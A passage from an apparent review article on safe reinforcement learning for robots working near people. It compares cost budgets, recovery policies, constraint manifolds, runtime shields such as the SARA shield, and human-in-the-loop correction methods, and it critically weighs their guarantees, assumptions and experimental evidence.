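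To make that decision, SOOPER trains several neural networks to predict the results of the robot's actions. Their predictions differ more where they had less training data, so the method uses this disagreement to measure uncertainty. For any action a in state s, it computes a pessimistic cost, Q(s, a), which is the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the fallback policy to the end of the episode, plus a penalty for disagreement at every step.

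SOOPER also keeps a running total of the cost already incurred in the episode. The learning policy acts only if

cost so far + γ^t · Q(s, a) < d

and otherwise the fallback policy chooses the action. Suppose the budget is 25 and the arm has already incurred 12. For one reach across the table, the networks predict 6 more points of cost and the penalty for disagreement adds 4. The total is 22, so the arm may go ahead. For a less familiar reach with the same prediction, the penalty is 9, the total comes to 27, and the fallback policy acts instead.

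The rule tracks harm as it accumulates, so the robot can use whatever remains of its harm budget. It can enter places that the fallback policy would always avoid, provided that the fallback policy could still finish the episode within budget from there. As the robot collects more data, the networks' predictions differ less, the penalties shrink, and the rule becomes less restrictive.

The learning policy does most of its practice in episodes that the networks simulate. An episode ends early if it reaches a point where the fallback policy would take over in reality. The simulated robot then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback policy would have earned from that point. If the fallback policy would earn 4 and a route within the harm limit would earn 7, ordinary reinforcement learning will find the second route without a separate penalty for harm. A bonus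 for visiting places where the networks disagree encourages useful exploration. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, measured harm stayed high on the two tasks they examined, because nothing in the training discouraged the policy from triggering the fallback.

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of training. It rests on four assumptions:

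- Random disturbances follow a normal distribution and are independent from step to step.
- The robot's motion, reward and cost vary smoothly, with known bounds on how fast they change and how complicated the motion can be.
- The model's stated uncertainty is wide enough to contain the truth.
- The fallback policy meets the budget under every model that is plausible at the start.

A second theorem shows that the total reward lost while learning, compared with the best permitted policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, so the method does not rely on staying overly cautious for ever to keep within the limit.

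The δ in the safety theorem covers the chance that the model is wrong. Even if the model is right, the theorem limits the expected cost, not the cost of each episode. The running total makes high-cost episodes less likely but does not rule them out. The smoothness assumption also fits a car on a floor better than an arm that strikes a hand, since contact forces change within milliseconds. In practice, the method relies on ensembles of neural networks, whose uncertainty estimates performed well in the experiments but have not been proven wide enough.

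Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including walking, balancing a pole and driving among hazards. They trained each fallback policy under altered physics, so learning began with a mismatch like the sim-to-real gap. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, it performed at least as well as every rival method that also stayed within the limit. The researchers usually estimated harm by averaging over 128 episodes, so these results, like the theorem, concern average harm, not the harm in any one episode. SOOPER also stayed within its limits when they disturbed each command at random by up to an eighth of the command's full range.

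A real remote-controlled race car, receiving 60 commands a second, then learned to reach a goal behind three tyres. The fallback policy came from a simulator, and the rest of the learning took place on the car. In all five runs, the car stayed within its limit on harm throughout and ended with roughly twice the reward of the fallback policy. A second experiment, in which the fallback policy came from 25,000 recorded steps (about ten minutes) of real driving, had a similar result.

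The cost in these trials is closer than most to a physical measure of harm. Hitting a tyre adds a cost proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so a hard crash counts for more than a gentle touch, and leaving the arena adds a fixed cost. But the tyres did not move, and a motion-capture system supplied the car's position. To use SOOPER at the shared table, engineers would need a fallback policy whose expected cost stays within the budget however the person plausibly behaves, and finding one is already a large part of the problem.

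Vignola and colleagues, some of whom also worked on SOOPER, replace the penalty for disagreement with a set of sampled models. A policy is acceptable only if it meets a slightly stricter limit on harm in every model. In three runs on a similar race car, the method kept harm within the limit while improving on the starting policy. A version that checked only the average prediction caused more harm during training. The formal guarantee can require a very large number of sampled models, far more than the researchers used. They also note that the method learns in separate episodes, so someone must return the car to the start after each one.

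### Recovery policies

A simpler design has no budget and instead switches policies when the robot is close to a violation. Recovery RL, which Thananjeyan and colleagues published in 2021, learns from a set of earlier failures to estimate how likely an action is to lead to a violation. If the estimate is too high, a separate recovery policy takes over. Some of the harm therefore happens earlier, when somebody collects the failures. That is acceptable if the failures are dropped cups or simulated collisions, but there is no ethical way to collect examples of injuries.

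In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022), Yang, Zhang and colleagues applied a method with two policies, a learning policy and a recovery policy, to a four-legged robot. The recovery policy takes control when the robot is too low or tilted too far but can still recover. The learning policy gets control back only if all the states predicted by an approximate model of the robot's motion are safe. The algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the recovery policy takes control, which discourages the learning policy from entering states that require recovery.

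*Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) reports that the physical robot learned an energy-saving walk and a narrow "catwalk" gait from scratch without falling. It fell four times while learning to balance on two legs, a skill it had first practised in simulation. In total, the robot fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes of operation. In separate simulated tests, the method led to 48.6% fewer falls on average than the methods it was compared with.

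The robot's reliance on the recovery policy varied widely between tasks. In the energy-saving walk, use of the recovery policy dropped from 20% to almost zero, so the walking policy had become stable by itself. In two-leg balancing, it dropped only from 82.5% to 67.5%. The robot's low fall count in that task still depended on the recovery policy, and the robot would fall more often if engineers removed that policy after training.

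Rescue also distorts learning. If the recovery policy rescues the robot after a bad step and the episode goes on to earn reward, a standard algorithm may credit the policy that made the bad step. *SafeExplorer* (2026) corrects for this bias when it calculates policy updates. It also rejects a budget for falls. Because a falling robot can injure a bystander, the aim should be to make falls as rare as possible, rather than to permit a certain number in exchange for better performance. That is the right standard for serious injuries, but a budget is easier to defend when it limits near misses or light touches.

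### The constraint manifold

If engineers can write the limit as a formula, they can reshape the robot's choices so that every available action respects it. Liu and colleagues do this with a method called ATACOM. Suppose a gripper has to stay at least 20 cm from a barrier. Let k be 20 cm minus the current distance, so that the gripper is safe when k is zero or negative. The method adds a slack variable μ, which is the room that remains, and requires

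k + μ = 0, with μ never negative

The combinations of position and slack that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold, and the policy can choose only movements along it. Far from the barrier, the gripper can move almost freely. As the slack μ approaches zero, movement towards the barrier shrinks to zero, but the gripper can still move parallel to it. Even a random policy would stay on the safe side, so the robot can explore from the first episode without having to discover the limit.

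The method depends on an accurate model of the robot. Liu and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that played air hockey, with limits meant to protect its joints and keep it from hitting the table. With a correct model, the arm broke a limit in 0.1% of training episodes, mainly because it received only 50 commands a second and did not follow them perfectly. When the model overstated the arm's top speed, violations were more common.

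The policy, which had scored in 87% of attempts in simulation, then scored in only 12% with a real arm on a real table. The arm continued learning for 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours, while a second robot put the puck back after each shot. Its scoring rate fell at first, then rose to 71%. In evaluations every 500 episodes, the largest violation was close to zero. This is one of the strongest cases of a powerful arm improving by trial and error on real hardware.

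Unlike the fixed limits in air hockey, a person moves. In a simpler simulation, Liu and colleagues had a robot cross a space with ten obstacles that circled at up to 1.5 times the robot's top speed. The robot reached its target without a collision in 87% of episodes when it knew the obstacles' exact velocities, 58% when it had to estimate them from slightly noisy positions, and 24% when it treated the obstacles as stationary at each instant. Sometimes an obstacle was too fast to avoid, and sometimes several closed in at once and left no safe movement. The shared table is harder than this test in at least one respect, because a hand moving at 1.6 m/s is more than six times as fast as an arm limited to 0.25 m/s.

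Near the limit, the original method slows movements away from the barrier as well as towards it. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restricts only movements that bring the robot closer. In simulation, the robots learned faster and violations stayed close to zero. However, violations were slightly more common in the earliest stage of training, which is the worst time for them to increase when a robot is near people.

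### Limiting every policy update

Robust safe gradient flow returns to the original constrained problem but controls each change to the policy. In Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, V₀ measures how badly the policy does the task, and V₁ measures safety, with zero as the limit and negative values on the safe side. Each update ξ to the policy's parameters minimizes

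½‖ξ + ∇V₀‖², subject to αV₁ + ∇V₁·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

The first expression favours the change that would improve task performance fastest. The second restricts how far that change may push the policy towards the limit. When V₁ is well below zero, the policy can still move towards the limit, but when V₁ is zero, only changes that make the policy safer are allowed. The constants α and β control how cautiously the policy approaches the limit.

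With exact measurements and small enough steps, a policy that starts within the limit would stay within it through every update. Real algorithms have to estimate the safety measure, V₁, from a finite number of episodes, often with some bias. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, any violation during training stays below a bound equal to the bias plus a sampling error that shrinks as the number of episodes grows. If the first policy is unsafe, its violation decays towards the same bound. The safety measure can be the probability of a collision in an episode, which is more useful near people than total cost.

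The difficulty is the number of episodes the theorem requires. Suppose the safety measure records only whether an episode contains a violation, and engineers want its sampling error below one percentage point, with 95% confidence over 1,000 updates. One part of the theorem's requirement is then about 226,000 episodes before each update. At ten seconds per episode, a single robot would need 26 days for each update. The other part grows with the number of parameters in the policy and is far more demanding for a neural network.

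Mestres and colleagues say that their experiments do not meet this requirement, and that the policies were much safer than the theorem guarantees. They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl. For walking, the limits covered the height and tilt of the body and its balance over the feet. For squatting, the body had to stay at least 40 cm above the floor. The robot broke these limits in far fewer episodes with their method than with standard reinforcement learning. On squatting, their method was also safer than CPO and a Lagrangian method, and its rewards were similar to those of the Lagrangian method. A fixed penalty on violations worked about as well once the researchers had tuned its size, but the right size depended heavily on the task.

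All of that learning took place in simulation. The researchers then copied the finished policies to the humanoid, which performed the movements without further training. They did the same with a small Crazyflie drone, which avoided approaching obstacles on its first real flights. These results are good evidence that constrained training can produce policies that work on a physical robot, but because the physical humanoid never explored, they are not evidence that a humanoid can explore safely.

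Papers often describe both kinds of result as hardware experiments, but the difference matters here because a robot that learns on hardware makes its mistakes where people may be nearby.

| Robot | Where its policy learned | What the limits covered |
|---|---|---|
| Race car, Wendl and colleagues | Simulation or recorded driving, then on the car | Collisions with tyres and leaving the arena |
| Race car, Vignola and colleagues | Recorded driving, then on the car | Collisions with tyres |
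| Four-legged robot, energy-saving walk and catwalk | On the robot, from scratch | Falls |
| Four-legged robot, two-leg balance | Simulation, then on the robot | Falls |
| Air-hockey arm, Liu and colleagues | Simulation, then about 24 hours on the arm | Joint limits and collisions with the table |
| Unitree G1 humanoid | Simulation only | Posture and balance |
| Crazyflie drone | Simulation only | Collisions and leaving the arena |

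The robots that learned on hardware did so with few or no recorded violations, a result that would have been hard to find ten years ago. But their limits concerned tyres, tables and the robots' own bodies, not people, who can reach into a robot's path.

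## Can a shield stop every dangerous action?

A shield, the program that checks each of a robot's actions in advance, can stop every action that would break its safety rule, provided that its assumptions about the robot and the person are true. No robot can predict exactly when someone will reach into its path, so near people the shield works out everywhere a person could be in the next fraction of a second and makes sure the robot can stop before the person reaches its path. But the safety rule may leave out some kinds of harm, and people do not always move as assumed.

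### A game against the environment

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) set out the basic theory in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They build a shield from a simplified model of how the environment can change and a rule about what must never happen. They write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events.

One example is a program that learns to run a hot-water tank cheaply. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

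Checking only the current water level would not prevent an overflow. If the valve opens at 95 litres, up to 6 litres may flow in before it can close again, possibly with nothing flowing out. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. As with the arm that swings at full speed towards a hand, the action makes harm unavoidable before any harm occurs.

To find such limits, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game. At each turn, the environment makes any move that the model allows, and then the controller chooses an action. A computer finds all the states from which the controller can avoid breaking the rule forever, whatever the environment does. These are the winning states. For the tank, the game has 602 states in total. The shield blocks every action that could lead out of the winning states and allows all others.

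A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses, or correct an unsafe choice afterward. In simulation, a car learning to drive around a block without a shield was still hitting walls at the end of training. With a shield, it never crashed and learned faster.

Newer tools do much of this work automatically. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates the model from a grid world, calculates the risk of every action and hides the risky ones from the learner. Engineers can also choose to accept a small probability of harm, such as 0.01 or 0.001. In a slippery world with pools of lava, this threshold determines how far the learner has to stay from the lava.

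Listing every state works for a tank or a grid, but not for a robot arm. An arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds. Dividing each of these into only ten levels gives a trillion states, even without including the person. Methods for continuous motion can also scale poorly. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reports that one of them, Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability analysis, becomes infeasible beyond four variables.

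### Checking a robot arm 250 times a second

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) avoids this problem with a shield that checks only the arm's next movement, while the arm is running, instead of working out the answer for every state in advance. The shield enforces speed and separation monitoring, so the arm must stop completely before a person can reach it.

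The policy chooses new target angles for the joints about five times a second. A hand moving at 2 m/s can travel 40 cm during one action, so an action that was safe when the policy chose it can become dangerous before the arm has finished it. The shield makes 250 checks a second, about 50 during each action, and the hand travels less than 1 cm between checks.

The process has four steps:

1. A planner computes an intended trajectory, which would take the arm smoothly to the policy's target.
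2. The shield takes the next 4 milliseconds of the intended trajectory and adds a failsafe trajectory, which brakes the arm to a full stop along the same path.
3. It computes every place the arm could occupy until it has stopped, and every place the person could occupy in that time.
4. If the two regions do not overlap, the arm carries out the next 4 milliseconds of the intended trajectory. If they do overlap, the arm follows the failsafe trajectory from the last successful check.

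The third step is reachability analysis. The shield encloses each body part and each link of the arm in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. It then enlarges the person's capsules to allow for measurement error and for movement at up to 2 m/s in any direction. The capsules cover more space than the person could reach, so the shield sometimes stops an arm that would have missed. If its assumptions are true, it never fails to stop an arm that would have hit the person. Capsules are quick to compare, and an average check took half a millisecond on a laptop.

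Hard braking lets the arm work closer to people. A joint turning at its top speed of 2 radians per second would take about 1.1 seconds to stop under the gentle limits for normal movement, and a person's hand could travel 2.3 m in that time. The failsafe trajectory brakes as hard as the manufacturer's limits allow, so the joint stops in a little under a quarter of a second, in which the hand could travel 45 cm.

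The proof of safety is by induction. The arm starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. Suppose that at some later check it has a verified way to stop. If the next check succeeds, the arm continues for 4 milliseconds and has a new verified way to stop. If the check fails, the arm uses the one it already has, comes to a standstill and can start again from there. The arm therefore has a safe stop available at every check for as long as it runs.

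This argument does not depend on the policy, so the guarantee holds throughout training, even in the first episode, when an untrained policy may issue random commands.

### 6,000 episodes beside a simulated person

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation with a motion-capture recording of a real person walking to a table and using a wrench there. They varied the person's position and starting time between episodes. The arm had to reach a target without hitting the person, and a collision ended the episode.

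When the targets were random, the unshielded arm had a safety-critical collision in about 1,200 of the 6,000 training episodes (about 20%), while the shielded arm had none. By the end of training, both reached the target in about 65% of episodes, although the unshielded arm learned slightly faster.

In about 10% of the shielded arm's episodes, the person walked into the arm while it was standing still, which the safety rule permits. Another 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way to the target.

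In a separate task, the shortest path to the target ran through the person. The unshielded arm hit the person in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of episodes later on. It never learned to get past them. Neither a large penalty for collisions nor a policy that issued commands more often improved its training. The shielded arm learned to go around the person. Collisions ended the unshielded arm's episodes, so it rarely found out what lay beyond the person, whereas the shielded arm just stopped and could then try another route.

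The absence of collisions is weak evidence about safety around real people, because the simulated person came from a single recording and never reacted to the arm. If the simulation meets the shield's assumptions, the proof already rules out safety-critical collisions, so their absence mainly confirms that the software works. The finding that an arm can still learn under such a strict rule, and sometimes learns better, is more informative.

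### Permitting gentle contact

The SARA shield, which Thumm and colleagues first posted in 2024 and revised in 2025, keeps the cycle of intended and failsafe trajectories but replaces the ban on contact with power and force limiting. For each link of the arm and each part of the body, a movement is acceptable if one of these conditions holds:

- The link and the body part cannot touch.
- They can touch, but the arm cannot clamp the body part, and the link's energy is below the limit for a free contact.
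- The arm could clamp the body part, but the link's energy is below the limit for a clamped contact.

The shield uses reachability analysis to tell free contacts from clamped ones. A hand can get trapped against the table only if it can reach both the table and the arm, the gap between the table and the arm is no wider than the hand, and part of the arm is moving towards the table. If any of these conditions fails, the shield applies the limit for a free contact. It similarly checks for body parts that two links of the arm could pinch. If two hands could end up on top of each other, it treats them as one thicker body part.

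Thumm and colleagues tested the SARA shield on the same recordings of people at a table that they had used to test simpler safety rules. The arm repeated a pick-and-place movement, and the results table shows how much of its full-speed path it covered.

| Method | Share of the path covered |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever anyone enters a fixed zone | 6.8% |
| Stop at the last possible moment, as in Thumm and Althoff | 59.2% |
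| Permit contact, but assume that any contact could clamp the person | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

The gap between 6.8% and 92.6% is impressive, but the earlier shield is a fairer comparison than a fixed zone, which is the crudest alternative. Allowing gentle contact adds 23 percentage points to the earlier shield's result, and distinguishing free contacts from clamped ones adds another 10.

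A real arm working beside a person had similar results. It covered 93.7% of its path with the SARA shield and 55.9% when it stopped at the last possible moment. The similarity is reassuring because the simulation used recordings of people beside a motionless robot. However, the arm was repeating a planned movement in both tests. A policy that is still learning makes stranger movements and would probably have to slow down more often.

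To check the limits for clamped contact, Thumm and colleagues drove the arm into a force gauge that stood in for five parts of the body. They used four gripper shapes and took five measurements for each combination of shape and body part. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. The researchers entered the body part's position by hand, so the experiment tested whether the arm slowed down enough, but not whether the system could find a person.

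To test free contact, the researchers had the arm strike a pendulum weighing between 1.1 and 6.1 kg and used the height of its swing to measure the energy it received. They set the shield's limit to five values between 0.1 and 0.7 J, and the pendulum always received less than the limit. This is weaker evidence, because a pendulum receives only part of the arm's energy. Even in a perfectly elastic collision, the lightest pendulum would receive only about two-thirds of the energy of an arm with an effective mass of 4.3 kg. At higher speeds, the measured energy was far below the limit, which Thumm and colleagues suggest may mean that the collisions were not elastic.

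Some of the limits are odd. For a free contact with the hand, the SARA shield permits 0.49 J from a blunt surface but 2 J from a wedge. It would therefore let a 4.3 kg arm hit someone's hand at 0.48 m/s with a smooth gripper and at 0.97 m/s with a wedge-shaped one. The blunt limit comes from the ISO standard, while the wedge limit comes from experiments on skin damage. A blow that does not break the skin can still hurt, so engineers would be wise to use the lower limit.

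### The assumptions behind the guarantee

Both shields require the person's position to within a stated error, and the SARA shield also requires it within a stated delay. In the laboratory, a motion-tracking system supplied this information. In a kitchen, a cupboard door may hide a hand from the camera, or an adult may block its view of a child. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a robot with proven safety also needs a perception system whose errors engineers have verified.

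A shield can treat every hidden space as though someone might be in it, but the robot then has to stop more often. In some of the simulations in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, obstacles could hide behind each other, so Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) gave the shield the exact position of every obstacle, which no robot in a home would have.

The guarantee also depends on a maximum speed for the person. Thumm and Althoff assume 2 m/s and the SARA shield uses 1.6 m/s, though both figures come from the same standard on how fast people approach machinery. Someone who lunges to catch a falling cup can easily move faster. In the time the joint in the earlier example takes to stop, a hand moving at 3 m/s would travel 68 cm instead of the 45 cm the shield allowed for, so it could reach the arm while the arm was still moving. Engineers could assume a higher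 speed, but the arm would then have to stop for people who are farther away.

Stopping the robot must also be safe. This is a reasonable assumption for an arm bolted to a table, but an arm that stops after pinning someone's hand may keep the hand trapped. Thumm and colleagues therefore added a separate reaction to contact, based on a force sensor, to limit how much the arm presses on the person after the first impact.

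The assumption that stopping is safe is false for a balancing humanoid, which will fall if it freezes in mid-step, possibly onto the person it stopped to protect. Its shield would need another safe state, such as standing balanced on both feet, and would have to prove that the robot could always reach it. That is much harder than proving that an arm can brake, because it depends on the robot's footing and on whether anyone bumps into it. Thumm and colleagues leave humanoids to future work.

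Even in simpler settings, stopping is not always safe. In one simulated task, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff had a robot press the correct one of several buttons. The correct button could become incorrect just as the robot touched it, so the robot could break the rule without moving. The researchers left the buttons out of the shield, and the robot kept making mistakes with them but avoided every other kind of violation.

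A shield also protects people only from the harms its rule covers. The SARA shield compares the positions and energy of the arm with the positions of people's bodies, but it has no rule about hot coffee in the gripper. Once the gripper lets go of a glass, the glass is no longer part of the arm, so the shield does not check where it will land. The SARA shield does have limits for sharp grippers and tools, but engineers have to specify the shape in advance. If a cup breaks in the gripper, those limits do not account for the new sharp edge.

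Engineers could add rules for many of these dangers, for example by treating a held object as another link of the arm. But they would have to think of each danger beforehand, and each new rule makes the check slower or more restrictive.

Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often write rules that do not count a collision as a violation if another party made it inevitable. Under such a rule, a person walking into a stationary robot arm would not count as a violation. This is a sensible way to assign blame, but the person may still be bruised.

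A weaker guarantee does not remove these difficulties. *X-Safe* (2026) offers a probabilistic guarantee against collisions, which engineers can transfer between different robot arms. However, the guarantee applies only if the surroundings hardly move, so it does not cover a person reaching for a spoon.

Still, a shield's assumptions are easier to check than those behind constrained reinforcement learning. Before the robot starts learning, engineers can measure how quickly its arm brakes and how accurately a camera tracks a hand, but they cannot measure a cost that the robot has to learn from experience.

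### How correction changes what the robot learns

Suppose the policy commands the arm to move 10 cm towards a person, but only the first 6 cm would be safe. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways a shield can handle this. Action replacement substitutes a safe action, such as a full stop or a random movement within the safe range. Action projection picks the safe action closest to the original, here a 6 cm movement. Action masking removes the unsafe options before the policy chooses.

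Projection preserves as much of the policy's choice as possible, but it turns every command between 6 and 10 cm into exactly 6 cm, so the robot spends too much of its training at the edge of the safe range. Krasowski and colleagues found that this often left fewer safe actions for the next step. After several unsafe commands in a row, the robot could have almost no room to move. Small rounding errors also matter more at the edge.

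Krasowski and colleagues compared three methods on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. All three prevented every violation. On the drone task, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened less often than projection. The researchers advise against projection unless engineers already have the equations it needs. Neither task involved people, so the ranking may not hold for a robot arm at a shared table.

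When a shield replaces the policy's action with another, the learning algorithm may credit the wrong action for the result, as can also happen when a recovery policy takes over. The algorithm has to store the action the policy commanded, the one the shield carried out, or both as training data.

| What the algorithm stores | Effect on learning |
|---|---|
| The policy's action with the reward that followed | The unsafe command gets credit for the safe action's result |
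| The policy's action with a penalty | The policy learns to avoid commands that trigger the shield |
| The shield's action with its reward | The record is accurate, but the unsafe command goes unpunished |
| The policy's action with a penalty, and the shield's action with its reward | The algorithm learns from both |

In the drone experiments, storing the policy's own action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Storing the shield's action helped when the shield used projection but hurt when it used replacement. A likely reason is that some algorithms are designed to learn only from the current policy's actions, and a replacement can be very different from any action the policy would have chosen.

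Thumm and Althoff store the policy's own action without a penalty. Their reward is −1 for every step until the arm reaches its target, so a policy that steers towards the person loses reward only for the time the arm spends waiting. This is enough to teach the arm to go around someone who blocks the shortest path. But if someone is about to step aside, the arm may reach its target fastest by heading straight for them and letting the shield stop it if necessary.

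Alshiekh and colleagues saw this risk of over-reliance from the beginning. If an unsafe command earns the reward of the safe action that replaced it, the best policy may well include unsafe commands. Penalizing these commands discourages them but does not guarantee that they disappear. The shield therefore has to stay on after training, even if the robot has never hit anyone, since the policy may be dangerous without it.

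### Fewer emergency stops

Emergency stops are jerky. They can unsettle people and strain the robot, which then needs time to start moving again. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff measured how often these stops happened when a simulated arm learned to reach targets near a person. The shield intervened in up to 7.5% of steps early in training and about 2.5% later. In a full episode of 400 steps, that means up to 30 interventions early on and about 10 later.

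One remedy is to penalize the policy for triggering the shield, but the right penalty is hard to find. On the button task, a penalty of 0.01 did not change how often the shield stepped in. With a penalty of 0.1, the policy avoided the shield so strongly that it did much worse at the task. A Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty automatically, failed to learn a good policy for the arm even after extensive tuning.

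Thumm, Pelat and Althoff had more success with an extra check before each action. The ordinary shield checks only whether the next few milliseconds are safe, so the arm can start an action that it will later have to abandon. The extra check covers the whole action and the stop after it. If the arm might come into contact with the person in that time, the program changes the action before the arm starts.

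Two methods change a proposed action that fails the safety check. Proactive replacement tests random alternatives until one passes. Proactive projection looks for the farthest clear point on a straight line towards the original destination. If no alternative passes, the robot takes a neutral action, such as not moving. Both methods cut interventions to about 0.25% of steps, or one per episode. Replacement didn't reduce the arm's performance, and projection reduced it slightly. On the Safety Gym tasks, however, replacement was less effective because it often failed to find a safe alternative.

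The ordinary shield keeps running underneath, so the guarantee does not depend on the extra check. The researchers also transferred the policies, trained entirely in simulation, to a real arm, and the extra check made its movements smoother there too. Neither this experiment nor the SARA tests involved a real arm learning by trial and error beside a real person.

How a safety program intervenes can matter as much as how often it does. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) studies policies that learn by copying demonstrations. If a safety program pushes such a robot sideways to avoid someone, the robot may end up in a position that no demonstration covered, and the policy may be unable to continue. The paper's method therefore slows the robot along its planned path and uses reachability analysis to check that it can stop in time.

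Römer and colleagues tested this in simulation and on three real tasks with people. Braking along the path preserved the policies' success rates, and task success was up to 68% higher than with methods that react to nearby obstacles. The policies were already competent and were not exploring. Braking along the path also cannot steer the robot around someone who stays in place, so the policy still has to find another route.

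## What do human supervisors prevent, and what does their attention cost?

A shield enforces only the rules that engineers wrote in advance, but a person watching the robot can recognise dangers that no rule covers, such as a cup that has just cracked in the gripper. Supervisors block dangerous actions before the robot carries them out, take control when a movement is going wrong, and reset the scene between attempts. Recent research is mostly about taking control, and its main aim is to get a stuck robot moving again rather than to protect anyone.

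### Blocking dangerous actions

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues tested blocking in Atari games. A person watched a program learn to play and blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe, such as entering the forbidden zone in Pong. The game carried out a safe action instead, and the program received a penalty. After about four hours, a second program, trained to imitate the person's decisions, took over the blocking for the rest of training.

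When catastrophes were easy to recognise, as in Pong, this method prevented all of them without slowing the learning. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more complicated, catastrophes became rarer but did not stop, because the learner found situations that the imitator misjudged.

Saunders and colleagues concluded that harder environments would require an infeasible amount of human labour. The imitator needs examples of dangerous actions, and a person has to watch all the harmless actions in between, so the safer the robot already is, the longer it takes to collect examples of its remaining mistakes. At the shared table, where the arm takes a dangerous action about every 33 minutes, collecting 500 examples would mean watching for 278 hours, or about 35 eight-hour shifts. If only one action in a million were dangerous, collecting 500 examples would take nearly 14 working years.

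A game can also pause while someone decides, but a robot arm that takes five actions a second leaves 200 milliseconds for each decision, too little time for a person to judge every action. People supervising real robots therefore mostly take control after a bad movement has begun.

### How HIL-SERL learns from takeovers

The usual starting point for this work is HIL-SERL, a method that Jianlan Luo and colleagues published in *Science Robotics* in 2025. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, describe a typical version, which works like this:

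1. A person performs the task 20 times by steering the arm with a SpaceMouse, a knob that can be pushed and twisted in any direction. The software stores these demonstrations in one collection of data.
2. The arm attempts the task with its current policy, and the software stores every step in a second collection.
3. The person watches and, if the arm goes wrong, overrides the policy with the SpaceMouse. Once the arm is back on course, the person lets go.
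4. The software stores the person's corrections in both collections.
5. A separate process keeps updating the policy, taking half of each batch of training data from each collection, and regularly sends the robot a new version.

Because the corrections are stored twice, the algorithm trains on them more often. Suppose the robot has taken 10,000 steps, with a person controlling 1,000 of them, and the demonstrations add another 2,000. The algorithm then trains on each corrected step about four times as often as on each step the robot took by itself.

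But takeovers can mislead the learning algorithm, just as shields and recovery policies can. If the arm swings towards someone's hand and the cup still ends up in the rack after the supervisor steers the arm away, the algorithm gives the swing some of the credit.

Liu, Liu and colleagues address this problem with a method called PACT. A small network, trained on the 20 demonstrations, estimates how far the task has progressed. If its estimate drops shortly before a takeover, PACT marks that stretch as a mistake and lowers the value that the algorithm assigns to it. (The value of an action is the total reward the algorithm expects to follow from it.) The size of the correction is

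A = max(Q(policy's action) − Q(person's action), 0)

where Q is the estimated value at the moment of the takeover. PACT subtracts all of A at the end of the marked stretch but only about 5% of it at the beginning, because earlier actions are less likely to have caused the problem.

*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) instead penalizes the three steps before a takeover, by 0.018, 0.03 and 0.05 points. Only the first two takeovers in an episode count, and success earns 10 points. An arm that needs two takeovers and then racks the cup therefore keeps about 9.8 of its 10 points, even if both takeovers stopped it from hitting someone's hand. The penalty is a reasonable way to speed up learning, but it is far too small to reflect how bad an injury is. The policy also learns by copying the person's corrections, which mattered more in the experiments. On an easy task, putting a peg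 in a hole, success fell from 100% to 92% without the penalty and to 20% without the copying.

### Less steering, about as much watching

Several methods from 2026 reduce how much of the training a person has to steer. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested one of them, *UniIntervene*, on one arm with five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel. Compared with HIL-SERL, it cut the average intervention rate from 34.3% to 14.6%, while success rose from 81% to 88%. Interventions fell on every task. The gain in success is less certain, because it amounts to seven more successes in 100 test episodes.

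UniIntervene decides when to step in by estimating, on a scale from 0 to 1, how close the robot is to finishing. If V_t is the estimate at step t, the risk score is

R_t = (1 − V_t) × Σ γ^i · (ε − ΔV_{t−i})

where ΔV is the change in the estimate at each recent step, ε is the progress expected per step, and γ gives older steps less weight. The score rises when progress stalls for several steps. A recovery policy then steers the arm towards a state from which an earlier attempt went well.

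Deng and colleagues designed this risk score to detect attempts that are not making progress, which they consider the main burden of human supervision. The score does not measure danger, so it stays low when an arm swings quickly past someone's face on its way to the rack, because the arm is progressing well at its task. Deng and colleagues still want a person present for rare or unsafe failures.

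The table compares three of the newer methods with HIL-SERL, as tested in the same paper.

| New method | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, new method | Intervention rate, HIL-SERL | Intervention rate, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniIntervene | 81% | 88% | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| PACT | 58% | 82.5% | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| UniIntervene++ | 83.7% | 89.7% | 54.0% | 0.8% |

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses between the learning policy and two automatic helpers, one that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration and one that follows a program written for the task. On average, a person controlled 0.77% of steps, but people and helpers together controlled 56%. Without the task program, the final policy failed every time on both tasks Lin and colleagues checked. The method still needed steering, but moved most of it from the supervisor to software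 that somebody had to write.

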